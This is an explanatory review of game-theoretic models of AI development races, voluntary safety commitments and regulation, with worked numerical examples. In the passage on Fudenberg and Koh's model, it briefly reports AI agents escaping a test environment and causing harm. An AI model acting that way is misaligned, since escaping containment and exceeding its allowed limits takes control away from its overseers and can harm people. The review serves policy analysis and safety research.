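In the simplest version, nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the situation in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Suppose one developer lowers its safety slightly. For each unit of safety it gives up, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins now carry more danger. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so in equilibrium

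**s = μ/(en)**

or complete safety if μ/(en) is 1 or more. Adding developers or enmity reduces safety, and making skill more important increases it.

The next table applies the paper's formulas for the chance of disaster, with μ = 2.

| Developers and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
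| Five, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, information makes the race more dangerous because a developer that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. When all developers know each other's capabilities, the strongest always wins, but it has to cut safety far enough that the runner-up has no reason to undercut it. The winner's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, so a smaller lead makes a disaster more likely. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.25, the winner's AI has a 75 percent chance of causing a disaster.

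Two of these patterns have exceptions. If skill matters much more (μ = 5, with e = 0.5) and each developer knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two developers to 1.3 percent with five. Only weak developers cut corners then, and the winner among five is less likely to be weak. When both μ and e are low, the race is safer if everyone knows all the capabilities than if each developer knows only its own.

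### Racing at an expected loss

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster never leaves a developer with a payoff below zero, so entering the race cannot make it worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which success itself can have a negative expected value. Companies compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the mental work people do, and each divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so whichever company succeeds is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical market size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the companies, but they still race.

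UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had joined the race, so while others race, the company "may as well participate" and hope to win.

Suppose, as an invented example, that success is worth 100 to the company that builds AGI first, a catastrophe costs every company 150 whoever causes it, and building AGI has a 50 percent chance of each. A company with no rivals would expect 50 − 75 = −25 from building it, and would not try. If a rival is building it, a company that stays out expects −75. If the company joins the race and has an even chance of finishing first, it expects 25 − 75 = −50. Joining is better by 25, although both companies would be better off if neither raced.

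The example assumes that a second company adds no danger. If its entry raised the chance of catastrophe above 62.5 percent, staying out would be better. A company would have another reason to stay out if it believed that doing so could slow its rivals.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which companies decide when to invest and deploy. Companies deploy at an expected loss because the winner stands to take nearly everything. Well-designed legal liability deters them from doing so.

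Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies may support regulation because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. The school's article suggests that this helps explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while investing billions. Executives could also behave this way because they think their own chances are good, so their behaviour is weak evidence for the model.

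The result complicates proposals to restrict computing power. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe reverses at the critical market size. With fewer competitors than that, extra resources can make the race safer because companies spend some of them on safety.

### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination problem

A race can be harmful without being a prisoner's dilemma, and what would end it depends on whether it is one. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, analyses this distinction for two countries, though the payoffs could equally describe two companies.

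Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with probability x, which is below one-half. If either accelerates, both lose c.

If its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This gains it (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the payoff from being first and B the payoff from being second, but accelerating also reduces its payoff by c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c. With the invented values A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12. If c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, but when both accelerate, each ends up with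 60 instead of the 70 it would get if both kept to the baseline.

If c is 15, a country whose rival stays at the baseline gets 70 by doing the same and 67 by accelerating, so mutual caution is now an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, because a country whose rival accelerates loses the 15 either way, and gets 55 by accelerating but 43 by holding back. The countries no longer need a penalty to deter cheating, but each needs good reason to believe the other will hold back.

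Repetition can also make caution stable. Suppose the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and if either accelerates once, both accelerate in every later round. In the example with c = 10, caution is stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in the current round is below five in six, assuming returns before AGI are the same at either pace. Above that, the game is too likely to end before the rival can retaliate.

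Abraham and colleagues note that their model leaves out public backlash. Fast development might cause minor accidents, and the public reaction might then stall the country that had accelerated, which would raise x. If x rose from 0.3 to 0.4 in the example, the gain from accelerating would fall from 12 to 6, and with c = 10 the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination problem. Expected backlash can therefore make restraint stable without any formal rule, as long as the backlash falls mainly on whoever accelerated.

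### Keeping pace with safety

In the RAND game, a country either accelerates or does not. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can choose any speed from zero (a pause) to one (racing) and change it at any moment. Fudenberg and Koh ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

A company's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the frontier is the capability of the more capable company. A safety threshold, which could represent alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between zero and one. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, both companies face a hazard of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard never falls as the gap between the frontier and the threshold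 widens, and it persists during a pause until the threshold catches up. Each unit of a company's own capability raises its profit by a proportion α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it by a smaller proportion β.

The arithmetic is simplest when the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. Suppose both companies start exactly on the threshold and discount future profits at rate r. If both pace at speed g, their profits grow at rate g(α − β) without danger, and the whole stream is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times current profit. If both race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the hazard acts as an additional discount, and the stream is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when

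**λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)**

The right side is the profit growth that both companies give up by pacing. With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2, the threshold is 0.1. If time is in years, that means a little under a 10 percent chance of disaster each year.

This condition compares two joint outcomes but doesn't determine which one the companies will reach. Fudenberg and Koh show that it also gives the lowest hazard at which permanent pacing can be an equilibrium. But racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α. The cutoffs differ because a leader that slows alone loses growth at the full rate α, while companies that slow together lose it only at the rate α − β, since each gains something from its rival's slower progress. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the higher cutoff is 0.25.

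| Hazard per year | Is permanent joint pacing an equilibrium? | Is racing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | No | Yes |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.25 | Yes | No |

Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each company expects its rival to do. With a hazard of 0.2 and r = 0.3, joint pacing is worth five years of current profit to each company, and joint racing is worth 3.3. But a company that expects its rival to race forever should race too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical cases, a company with a small lead can race at once or stay on the threshold until its rival catches up. Waiting lowers the leader's total value by about 1.5 percent if the rival then keeps racing, so a leader that expects this doesn't wait. It slows down if it expects the rival to pace once they are level.

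Even when pacing is an equilibrium, companies that have gone too far past the safety threshold may no longer choose it. With the same numbers and neither company ahead, both will pause if safety would catch up within about 1.6 years. If it would take longer, both race on, because the danger and lost growth during the wait outweigh the benefit of pausing. A plan to pace later may therefore fail even if the companies intend to follow it.

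Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys its model. This lets a company cheat on joint pacing without its rival noticing at first. By the time the rival responds, the cheater has a lead equal to the lag multiplied by 1 − g, and it keeps that lead while both race. Pacing fails below the lower cutoff even without a lag, can work with any lag above the higher cutoff, and works between the two only if the lag is short enough. In the example, the longest lag that still allows pacing is about eight months with a hazard of 0.12 a year and more than four and a half years with a hazard of 0.2.

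This gives companies a reason to let outsiders observe unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing evaluators inside each company, such as staff from the testing organisation METR. However, their calculation assumes that a model creates neither profit nor danger until the company deploys it. The OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in July 2026 caused harm without being on sale, so a hidden lead may be more dangerous than the calculation implies.

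### The value of a month

Fudenberg and Koh identify the conditions under which companies would pace development but do not estimate how fast today's developers would go. Gan models one scenario numerically, following three developers through a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, each developer devotes a constant share of its computing power to capability research and 5 percent to safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. He also assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months regardless of what the developers do.

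Let x be the share that goes to capability research and T the length of the takeoff period in months. With Gan's baseline figures,

**2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x)**

At x = 0.5, the right side is 2.83 and T is 18 months. At x = 0.25, T is 22.1 months. Halving research delays a developer by only about four months because the developer reaches each later stage with more chips, so a long delay requires a very large cut in research.

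The danger comes partly from operating a model of a given capability and partly from training a stronger one. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both dangers. Delaying another month therefore adds exposure at the current stage but lowers the danger at every later stage. Gan defines the value of a month as the resulting net reduction in cumulative hazard.

Each developer accepts another month of delay only if the month's value exceeds what the developer gives up. If the developers follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they lose only by receiving profits later, which Gan puts at 0.25 percent a month. A developer deciding alone in a race requires 8.3 percent. Of that, 0.25 is the same loss from delayed profits. Another 0.5 arises because each developer counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, while its two rivals bear the rest. The remaining 7.5 comes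 from competition for a commercial prize, in which a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

| Situation | Share of computing power for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each developer counts all the hazard it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but each counts only a third of the hazard it adds | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
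| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The share of the added risk that Gan attributes to the contest depends on which of the two forces he removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If he first makes developers count all the hazard they add, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

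The figures in the first row are inputs. The 75 percent, like the 18 months, comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan fitted the contest to the 50 percent target. He acknowledges that this target largely determines the contest's share of the 8.3 percent. The calculation therefore shows what would have to be true for developers to race that fast at that level of danger. It provides no evidence that real developers face that danger.

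Changing the inputs affects some conclusions more than others. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months at full speed, the common rule stretches it to 84 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent, so the broad result holds. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap when Gan removes it first, 20 percent when he removes it second, and 44 percent on average. The hazard that developers impose on one another then becomes the larger cause. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, no contest, however strong or weak, reproduces the assumed speed, because impatience and the ignored hazard already make developers go faster than that. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. Those are not estimates for a takeoff this fast, so they do not refute the baseline, but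 they show how much the conclusions depend on it.

### One developer's restraint and the White House accord

If only one of Gan's three developers adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06 percent, its rivals cut their own share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction achieved when the limit applies to all three. If one developer cuts its research share to 10 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do. Acting alone then achieves about 30 percent of the reduction, only slightly more than under the stricter limit.

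The example is favourable to restraint because the rivals slow down. For small cuts, Gan finds that they do so only if the prize is large compared with what a developer keeps without winning it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. His baseline is exactly at the boundary between these two cases. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that a credible commitment by one company should lead its competitors to slow down and can leave everyone better off. In both models, one developer's caution can lead others to slow down, but Gan's results show that neither the direction nor the size of the response is certain.

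A voluntary pledge by all three developers would not hold in Gan's model either. At the pace set by the common rule, each developer gains 0.25 percent from one more month of delay, far below the 8.3 percent it demands, so each would do better by speeding up. Even a binding rule needs monitoring, because a developer could improve its odds of winning the prize by secretly breaking the rule.

Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary commitment by six companies to safety controls and outside audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each of the three developers in the model gains as much as before from going faster, and all three still race at 50 percent. This result follows from how he represents the accord and doesn't depend on data about what the companies have done since signing it.

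The audits could still reduce danger by leading developers to do more safety work. If every developer raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, which the accord does not require, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. But developers would also increase their research share from 50 to 75 percent, because safer development makes each month of delay less valuable. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1 percent. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit. Better safety work therefore helps considerably, even in this pessimistic model of the accord.

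Gan finds that one other policy, having every developer publish its capability findings immediately, slows the race as much as a common rule. Nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's models, so each would take into account all the danger it added. Gan presents this result as a benchmark because in practice developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

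### Results that depend on the assumptions

| Model | What competitors choose | Can they respond to each other? | What favours restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Level of safety | No | Less enmity, and skill that matters more than cutting corners |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources for speed or safety | No | Fewer companies, or a credible commitment |
| Abraham and colleagues | Baseline or accelerated pace | Only in the repeated version | A high shared cost and a way to verify restraint |
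| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed at every moment | Yes | High hazard and visible progress |
| Gan | Constant research share | No | A common rule or full publication |

Whether developers need a common rule depends largely on how quickly they can respond to each other. Gan's developers fix their research shares for the whole takeoff period, so a pledge to slow down fails because none can punish another for speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond at once, and when the hazard is high enough, they can sustain pacing without any outside authority. Real developers are somewhere in between, since they can change plans within weeks but have a limited view of each other's unreleased work. Across these models, though, a developer that slows down alone can't count on its rivals to follow, and a rule that binds them removes that uncertainty.

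More information makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model but makes pacing easier in Fudenberg and Koh's. These results are compatible because developers in the first model choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to take more risk. In the second, developers can respond over time, so more information helps them detect and punish cheating. The type of information also matters, since revealing capabilities may provoke rivals, while proving a slowdown may reassure them. Outside evaluators could reduce this tension by confirming a developer's pace without publishing everything its models can do.

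Models disagree about the effect of additional competitors, so it is less settled than the usual argument for consolidation suggests. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more companies make the race riskier, and so does Gan in the cases he calculates. In his baseline, research shares rise from 11 percent with two developers to 50 percent with three and 95 percent with four. But he holds the industry's total hazard constant at a given speed. If each developer instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, an extra competitor can lead the others to slow down, although total danger still rises in his examples. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) finds that two competitors are enough to create the danger and that further ones reduce recklessness. Polborn also co-wrote the paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, so the disagreement comes from how the models are built rather than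 from rival schools of thought.

Greater danger makes developers more careful in some models but not in others. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard favours pacing, and in the RAND game, a higher shared cost can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, however, a more damaging catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which companies race at a loss. One likely reason for the difference is that a leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can lower the hazard by slowing down, whereas a company that expects its rival to deploy anyway can't avoid the damage by waiting. If so, warnings about danger will slow developers only if they also believe that their own restraint would reduce it.

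These models mostly measure success by what the competitors gain and lose. In a disaster, companies lose their future profits in Fudenberg and Koh's model and their stake in the industry in Gan's, but neither loss includes the harm to everyone else. When Fudenberg and Koh's condition favours joint racing, it therefore shows only that racing benefits the companies. Gan's common rule maximises the developers' joint payoff, so the pace it sets might still be too fast for the public. The pace could also be too slow, because Gan leaves out what customers would gain from better models.

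The case for delay in both models also depends on safety improving with time. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold keeps rising during a pause, and Gan's developers keep learning at the same rate regardless of how capable their models are. When Gan removes that learning, delay only prolongs exposure, and developers would not slow down either when racing or under a common rule. If supporters of the surgical pause are right that researchers learn more from studying advanced systems, a month of delay early in the takeoff period adds less safety than Gan's figures imply, and a month near the end adds more.

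## Mathematical models that include a regulator

In the race models, nobody can stop a release. A regulator changes the problem because it reacts to what developers do, and developers can foresee its reaction. Models with a regulator can derive the chance of restriction from the choices of both sides, whereas a single developer has to estimate it. Economists studied this problem long before AI, looking at monopolists that feared price control and polluters that feared environmental law.

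### Restraint under threat

Glazer and McMillan (1992), in *Pricing by the Firm Under Regulatory Threat*, analyse a monopolist whose price is not yet regulated. Any legislator may propose a bill to regulate it. Drafting and promoting a bill takes effort, so a legislator is more likely to act when the firm's past prices suggest that the public would gain a lot from regulation. The firm foresees this and weighs profit against the risk of regulation. They prove that the firm always charges less than it would without the threat.

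A little restraint costs a firm little because profit barely changes near its maximum. Suppose a firm sells 100 − p units at price p and has no costs. Its profit is highest at a price of 50, where it earns 2,500, and it still earns 2,475 at a price of 45. If regulation would cost the firm 1,000 and the cut to 45 lowers the chance of regulation by five percentage points, the firm gives up 25 and saves an expected 50. Cutting the price to 40 would lower the chance by another five points, saving another 50 but costing another 75, so the firm stops at 45.

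By the same reasoning, a developer should drop the part of a release that alarms officials most and earns least. But this reduces the risk of restriction only if officials respond to the developer's conduct rather than to what the model can do. The argument also depends on profit being nearly flat around its peak. The proof therefore doesn't cover cases where a short delay loses a developer a large share of the market, as may happen when it has a close rival.

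*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models voluntary agreements that polluters join because legislation may otherwise follow. As Segerson and Wu (2006) describe the model, the regulator negotiates with one firm or an industry representative over how much pollution to cut. In an invented AI example, a law with a 50 percent chance of passing would delay a release by 60 days. The developer loses 1 unit per day of delay under a flexible agreement and 1.5 under a rigid law. Without an agreement, it expects to lose 0.5 × 60 × 1.5 = 45 units, so it will accept a voluntary delay of up to 45 days. The regulator expects 30 days of delay without an agreement, so if it cares only about delay, it will accept anything longer. They settle between 30 and 45 days, depending on who bargains better.

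Either result is shorter than the law's 60 days. If the law has an 80 percent chance of passing, however, the range becomes 48 to 72 days, and the agreement may be stricter than the law. OpenAI's acceptance of a limit on GPT-5.6 Sol resembles such a bargain, though outsiders don't know how likely OpenAI thought a harsher order was. Lobbying can also change a law's chance of passing, and in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, a green lobby and a polluter lobby compete to determine that chance. The model still always produces an agreement that raises welfare and is more efficient than the pollution quota the legislature would have imposed.

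An industry-wide threat is harder to bargain over. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, identify a free-rider problem, because every firm escapes the law if enough of the others act. Suppose that a government will impose a restriction costing each of three developers 10 unless at least two of them hold back, and that holding back costs 4. If two hold back, the third has no reason to join them, and neither of the two wants to leave, since leaving would save 4 but cost 10. But a developer that held back alone would lose 4 and still face the restriction, so it is also an equilibrium for none of them to hold back. In a race, the free rider also gets ahead of the other two. If that costs each of them a further 7, holding back costs 11, which is more than the restriction would, and the arrangement fails.

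Firms may act even before anyone opens negotiations. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms that regulate themselves so that consumers won't find it worthwhile to campaign for a law. If a law would be worth 100 to consumers and a campaign would cost them 30, voluntary improvements worth just over 70 are enough to prevent the campaign. If the campaign would cost 60, improvements worth just over 40 are enough. Firms therefore offer least where consumers find it hardest to organise. Under some conditions, both sides gain because they avoid paying for a political fight. The paper also finds some support for the model in US data, where firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals more where membership of conservation groups, a proxy for the threat of regulation, had grown.

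Early self-restraint can also leave the public worse off by weakening the threat of a law that backs a later agreement. In the example of the 60-day delay, suppose a developer's modest voluntary measures persuade officials to push less hard, so the chance of a law falls from 80 to 50 percent. The negotiated delay then drops from between 48 and 72 days to between 30 and 45. The measures leave the public better off only if they do more good than the lost days of delay would have done.

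### Growing faster than the law

Firms threatened with regulation don't always hold back. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes companies, such as Uber and Airbnb, for which changing the law is an important part of the business plan. Such a company starts in a legal grey area, or sometimes in breach of the law, and grows until a ban would anger many users. It then asks those users to press politicians for friendlier rules.

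In Glazer and McMillan's model, the risk of regulation rises with the firm's price. For a regulatory entrepreneur, the risk may rise with size at first and later fall. Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance of a ban at 100,000 users, 40 percent at 5 million and 15 percent at 100 million. Slow growth would keep it longer at the sizes where a ban is most likely, so the threat of a ban is a reason to expand quickly. Pollman and Barry argue from cases, which show that this strategy can work but not how often it fails. Companies that regulators stopped early are also less well known.

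The strategy works only if the regulator acts slowly. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their launch, without waiting for a vote in Congress, so Anthropic had little time to gain users who would miss them. Having more users may also not reassure officials who fear that some of them will misuse the model. Business customers who have already built products on a developer's models may protect it better from restriction, though this is conjecture.

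Legislators can also extend a law to cover activities that a company has moved out of its reach. In an example from Lancieri and colleagues, a US court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails it stored abroad. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which covers data wherever a US company keeps it. Lancieri and colleagues think one reason firms rarely move their activities to escape rules is that the firms expect such responses.

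### Detection in short and long races

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models an AI race with a simple regulator. A safe developer pays a cost in every round and needs W rounds to finish. An unsafe one pays nothing extra and works s times as fast, but it risks a setback that wipes out all its gains. In each round, someone may also discover its unsafe work, and it then loses that round's revenue. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

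These developers don't calculate an equilibrium. They tend to imitate whoever earns more, and Han and colleagues work out which behaviour becomes common. When the race is short, the final prize dwarfs the revenue from any single round, and two formulas describe the result. Let r be the chance of a setback. Developers are jointly better off if all are safe when

**r > 1 − 1/s**

and safe behaviour spreads when

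**r > 1 − 1/(3s)**

The formulas follow from the payoffs. Two safe developers get half the prize each. Two unsafe developers also split the prize, but they reach it s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − r, so each gets s(1 − r)/2, which is less than one-half when the first condition holds. The second condition compares combined payoffs against safe and unsafe opponents, since the behaviour with the higher total tends to spread. Safe developers get half the prize against one another and nothing against unsafe rivals. Unsafe developers get s(1 − r) times the prize against a safe rival and half that against an unsafe one. The table shows the zones when unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast.

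| Chance of a setback | Jointly better for developers | Behaviour that spreads | Effect of enforcing safety on developers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Lowers them |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Raises them |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little or none |

Neither formula includes the chance of being caught. In a short race it hardly matters, because an unsafe developer that gets caught loses one round's revenue and can still win the prize. Han and colleagues find the same even if the developer loses its revenue in every later round. To deter unsafe work in such a race, a penalty has to put the prize at risk. Suppose an unsafe developer could be disqualified and an undetected rival would then take the whole prize, as the model already assumes for revenue. With a setback chance of 60 percent and unsafe work 1.5 times as fast, a 24 percent chance of disqualification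 would be enough for safe behaviour to spread. This calculation extends the model and is not a published result.

In a long race, revenue from each round matters more than the prize at the end, and the chance of being caught becomes important. Han and colleagues use revenue of 4 per round and a safety cost of 1, so two safe developers earn 1 each per round. With a 20 percent chance of a setback and a 10 percent chance of being caught, two unsafe developers earn 1.58 each, and unsafe behaviour spreads. Raising the chance of being caught to 50 percent makes safe behaviour spread, but developers then earn only 1 each per round. Han and colleagues conclude that less monitoring would raise social welfare in such cases.

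That conclusion depends on defining social welfare as the developers' average payoff. If each unsafe developer also caused outsiders 0.6 units of harm per round, safe development would again be better overall. The formulas prove where enforcement helps or hurts developers under the model's assumptions, but not that it would hurt the public.

In a short race, regulation becomes more useful as the number of competitors grows. With more developers, it is more likely that at least one is unsafe and wins. This widens the range of risks at which developers would jointly prefer safety but drift towards unsafe behaviour. The range eventually includes the high risks in the table's bottom row, where safe behaviour would spread by itself with fewer developers. It is less clear whether today's race counts as short, since AI developers already earn large revenues while they invest in a much larger prize.

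Later models change who detects unsafe work and who punishes it. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users decide whether to adopt a system and whether to spend resources checking it. Stronger institutional punishment makes safe development more attractive in the long run, while weak enforcement can let unsafe developers persist or even dominate. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), journalists monitor developers and tell users which products to avoid. That model has no effective formal regulation, so the pressure on developers comes from users who refuse to adopt their products.

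In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) propose a way to reduce the risk of enforcing safety where it isn't needed. Developers choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement, and peers or an institution punish only signatories that break it. This produces socially beneficial outcomes in all the short races they consider. Because developers can refuse to sign, the agreement's value depends on what signatories gain by dealing with one another.

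### A release that changes the best rule

The regulator in those races has a fixed chance of catching unsafe work. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) instead models a regulator that can choose new rules after every model release. This regulator oversees a market in which two parties each pick a language model to bargain, trade or persuade on their behalf. It sets rules such as what information the parties share and how many rounds they have, aiming to make outcomes either as fair or as efficient as possible.

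One of their examples starts with four available models. Under the fairest rules, Alice earns 0.49, Bob earns 0.50 and the fairness score is 1.00. Alice then releases a fifth model. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it and fairness would fall to 0.976, so the regulator switches to rules under which fairness is 0.990. Neither party uses the new model under these rules, but Alice now earns 0.52 and Bob 0.46. Alice gains because the regulator changed the rules in response to a model she would otherwise have used. Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect.

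One study examined how often releasing a new AI model leads a regulator to change its rules even though nobody uses the model. It used an existing dataset of 587,000 decisions by 13 language models in 1,320 configurations of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. Each of more than 50,000 comparisons added one model to a set of available models and recalculated the equilibrium and the regulator's best rules. Many releases helped one party and hurt the other. In up to roughly three in ten of those cases, the regulator changed the rules and nobody used the new model. The old rules were no longer the best ones after 43 to 53 percent of releases.

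Letting the regulator ban one model made the effect more common. Its frequency rose from 25.0 to 40.6 percent in bargaining under a fairness goal, and from 18.3 to 35.7 percent in persuasion under an efficiency goal. A release can then change both which rules are best and which model is best to ban, and the regulator may do better by banning a model other than the new one. The effect eventually becomes rarer as the regulator gains the power to ban more models.

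These results come from an equilibrium calculation on measured payoffs, so they show that the effect arises with real models in controlled games, but not that any company has used it. The releases in the data were not strategic choices, and the simulated regulator knows every payoff and can change the rules freely. A government that changes its rules slowly would often be enforcing rules designed for an earlier set of models. The result suggests that an AI developer's release can change regulation because of what customers might do with the model, even if few of them adopt it. Applying that to safety rules is a conjecture, since the simulated regulator is designed to promote fairness or efficiency between two traders.

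### Weak rules that shift the burden

Regulation can also change how much a developer spends on safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The two invest in safety in turn, each at a cost that rises with the square of the improvement it makes. They share revenue, which grows with the safety of the finished product. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both.

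With the paper's simplest numbers and revenue split evenly, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50 when there is no regulation, and each earns 0.1875. If the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly less than it already achieves, the developer can stop investing, because the specialist must meet the standard and still makes a profit by doing so. Safety falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's profit drops to about 0.005.

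Laufer and colleagues prove that this result holds beyond the numerical example. In their one-attribute model, for every fixed split that gives both companies some revenue, there is a standard below the unregulated level of safety that makes the product less safe if it applies only to the specialist. The harm is larger when the developer gets more of the revenue. A later version of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* extends the warning to rules that fall mainly, not only, on specialists.

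They also prove that a suitable pair of rules can make both companies richer and the product safer. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. The companies would not do this on their own, because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but shares the benefit with the other. Even if the specialist promised to do more, it would do less than it had promised once the developer had invested. The rules make the promise credible, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

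The result depends on customers paying more for safer products. Laufer and colleagues find the same effects numerically in the version of the model that includes both safety and performance. Laufer told Fast Company Middle East that the model does not measure any existing law, but it shows that a developer expecting rules on other companies may cut its own safety work before it changes its release plans.

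*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines laws that exempt open-source models from some requirements, as the EU AI Act does. A developer chooses how open to make its model and pays a penalty if the model falls below the legal definition of open source. The developer's best choice can be to make the model just open enough to meet that definition. Developers with strong models tend to keep them closed because they can charge for access, and whether a higher penalty or a stricter threshold would change their decision depends on the model's initial performance.

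### Limited trials before general release

In the preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) ask what a regulator should do when nobody knows how harmful an AI model will be and the developer is more optimistic than everyone else. They model one developer over two periods. In the first period, the developer can sell to everyone or only to a limited number of users as a trial. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the AI model is. In the second period, the developer can expand sales or withdraw the AI model.

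Without a regulator, the developer releases the model too widely because it ignores most of the harm to other people. Suppose that each additional user gains 10 from the model but causes an expected 20 of harm, spread evenly over 1,000 households. If the developer suffers only as much as one household, it counts just 0.02 of harm per user and releases the model to everyone, and society has a net loss of 10 per user.

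Yet an immediate ban would prevent the regulator from learning whether the model is safe. Suppose a successful trial would show that the harm per user is either 2 or 38, with equal chances. If it is 2, society gains 8 from each user in the second period, and if it is 38, the regulator withdraws the model. The information is therefore worth an average of 4 per potential user. If the second period counts twice as much as the first, and the chance of learning the answer equals the square root of the share of households in the trial, the best trial covers 16 percent of households and has a 40 percent chance of producing an answer. If it produces none, the regulator blocks the general release.

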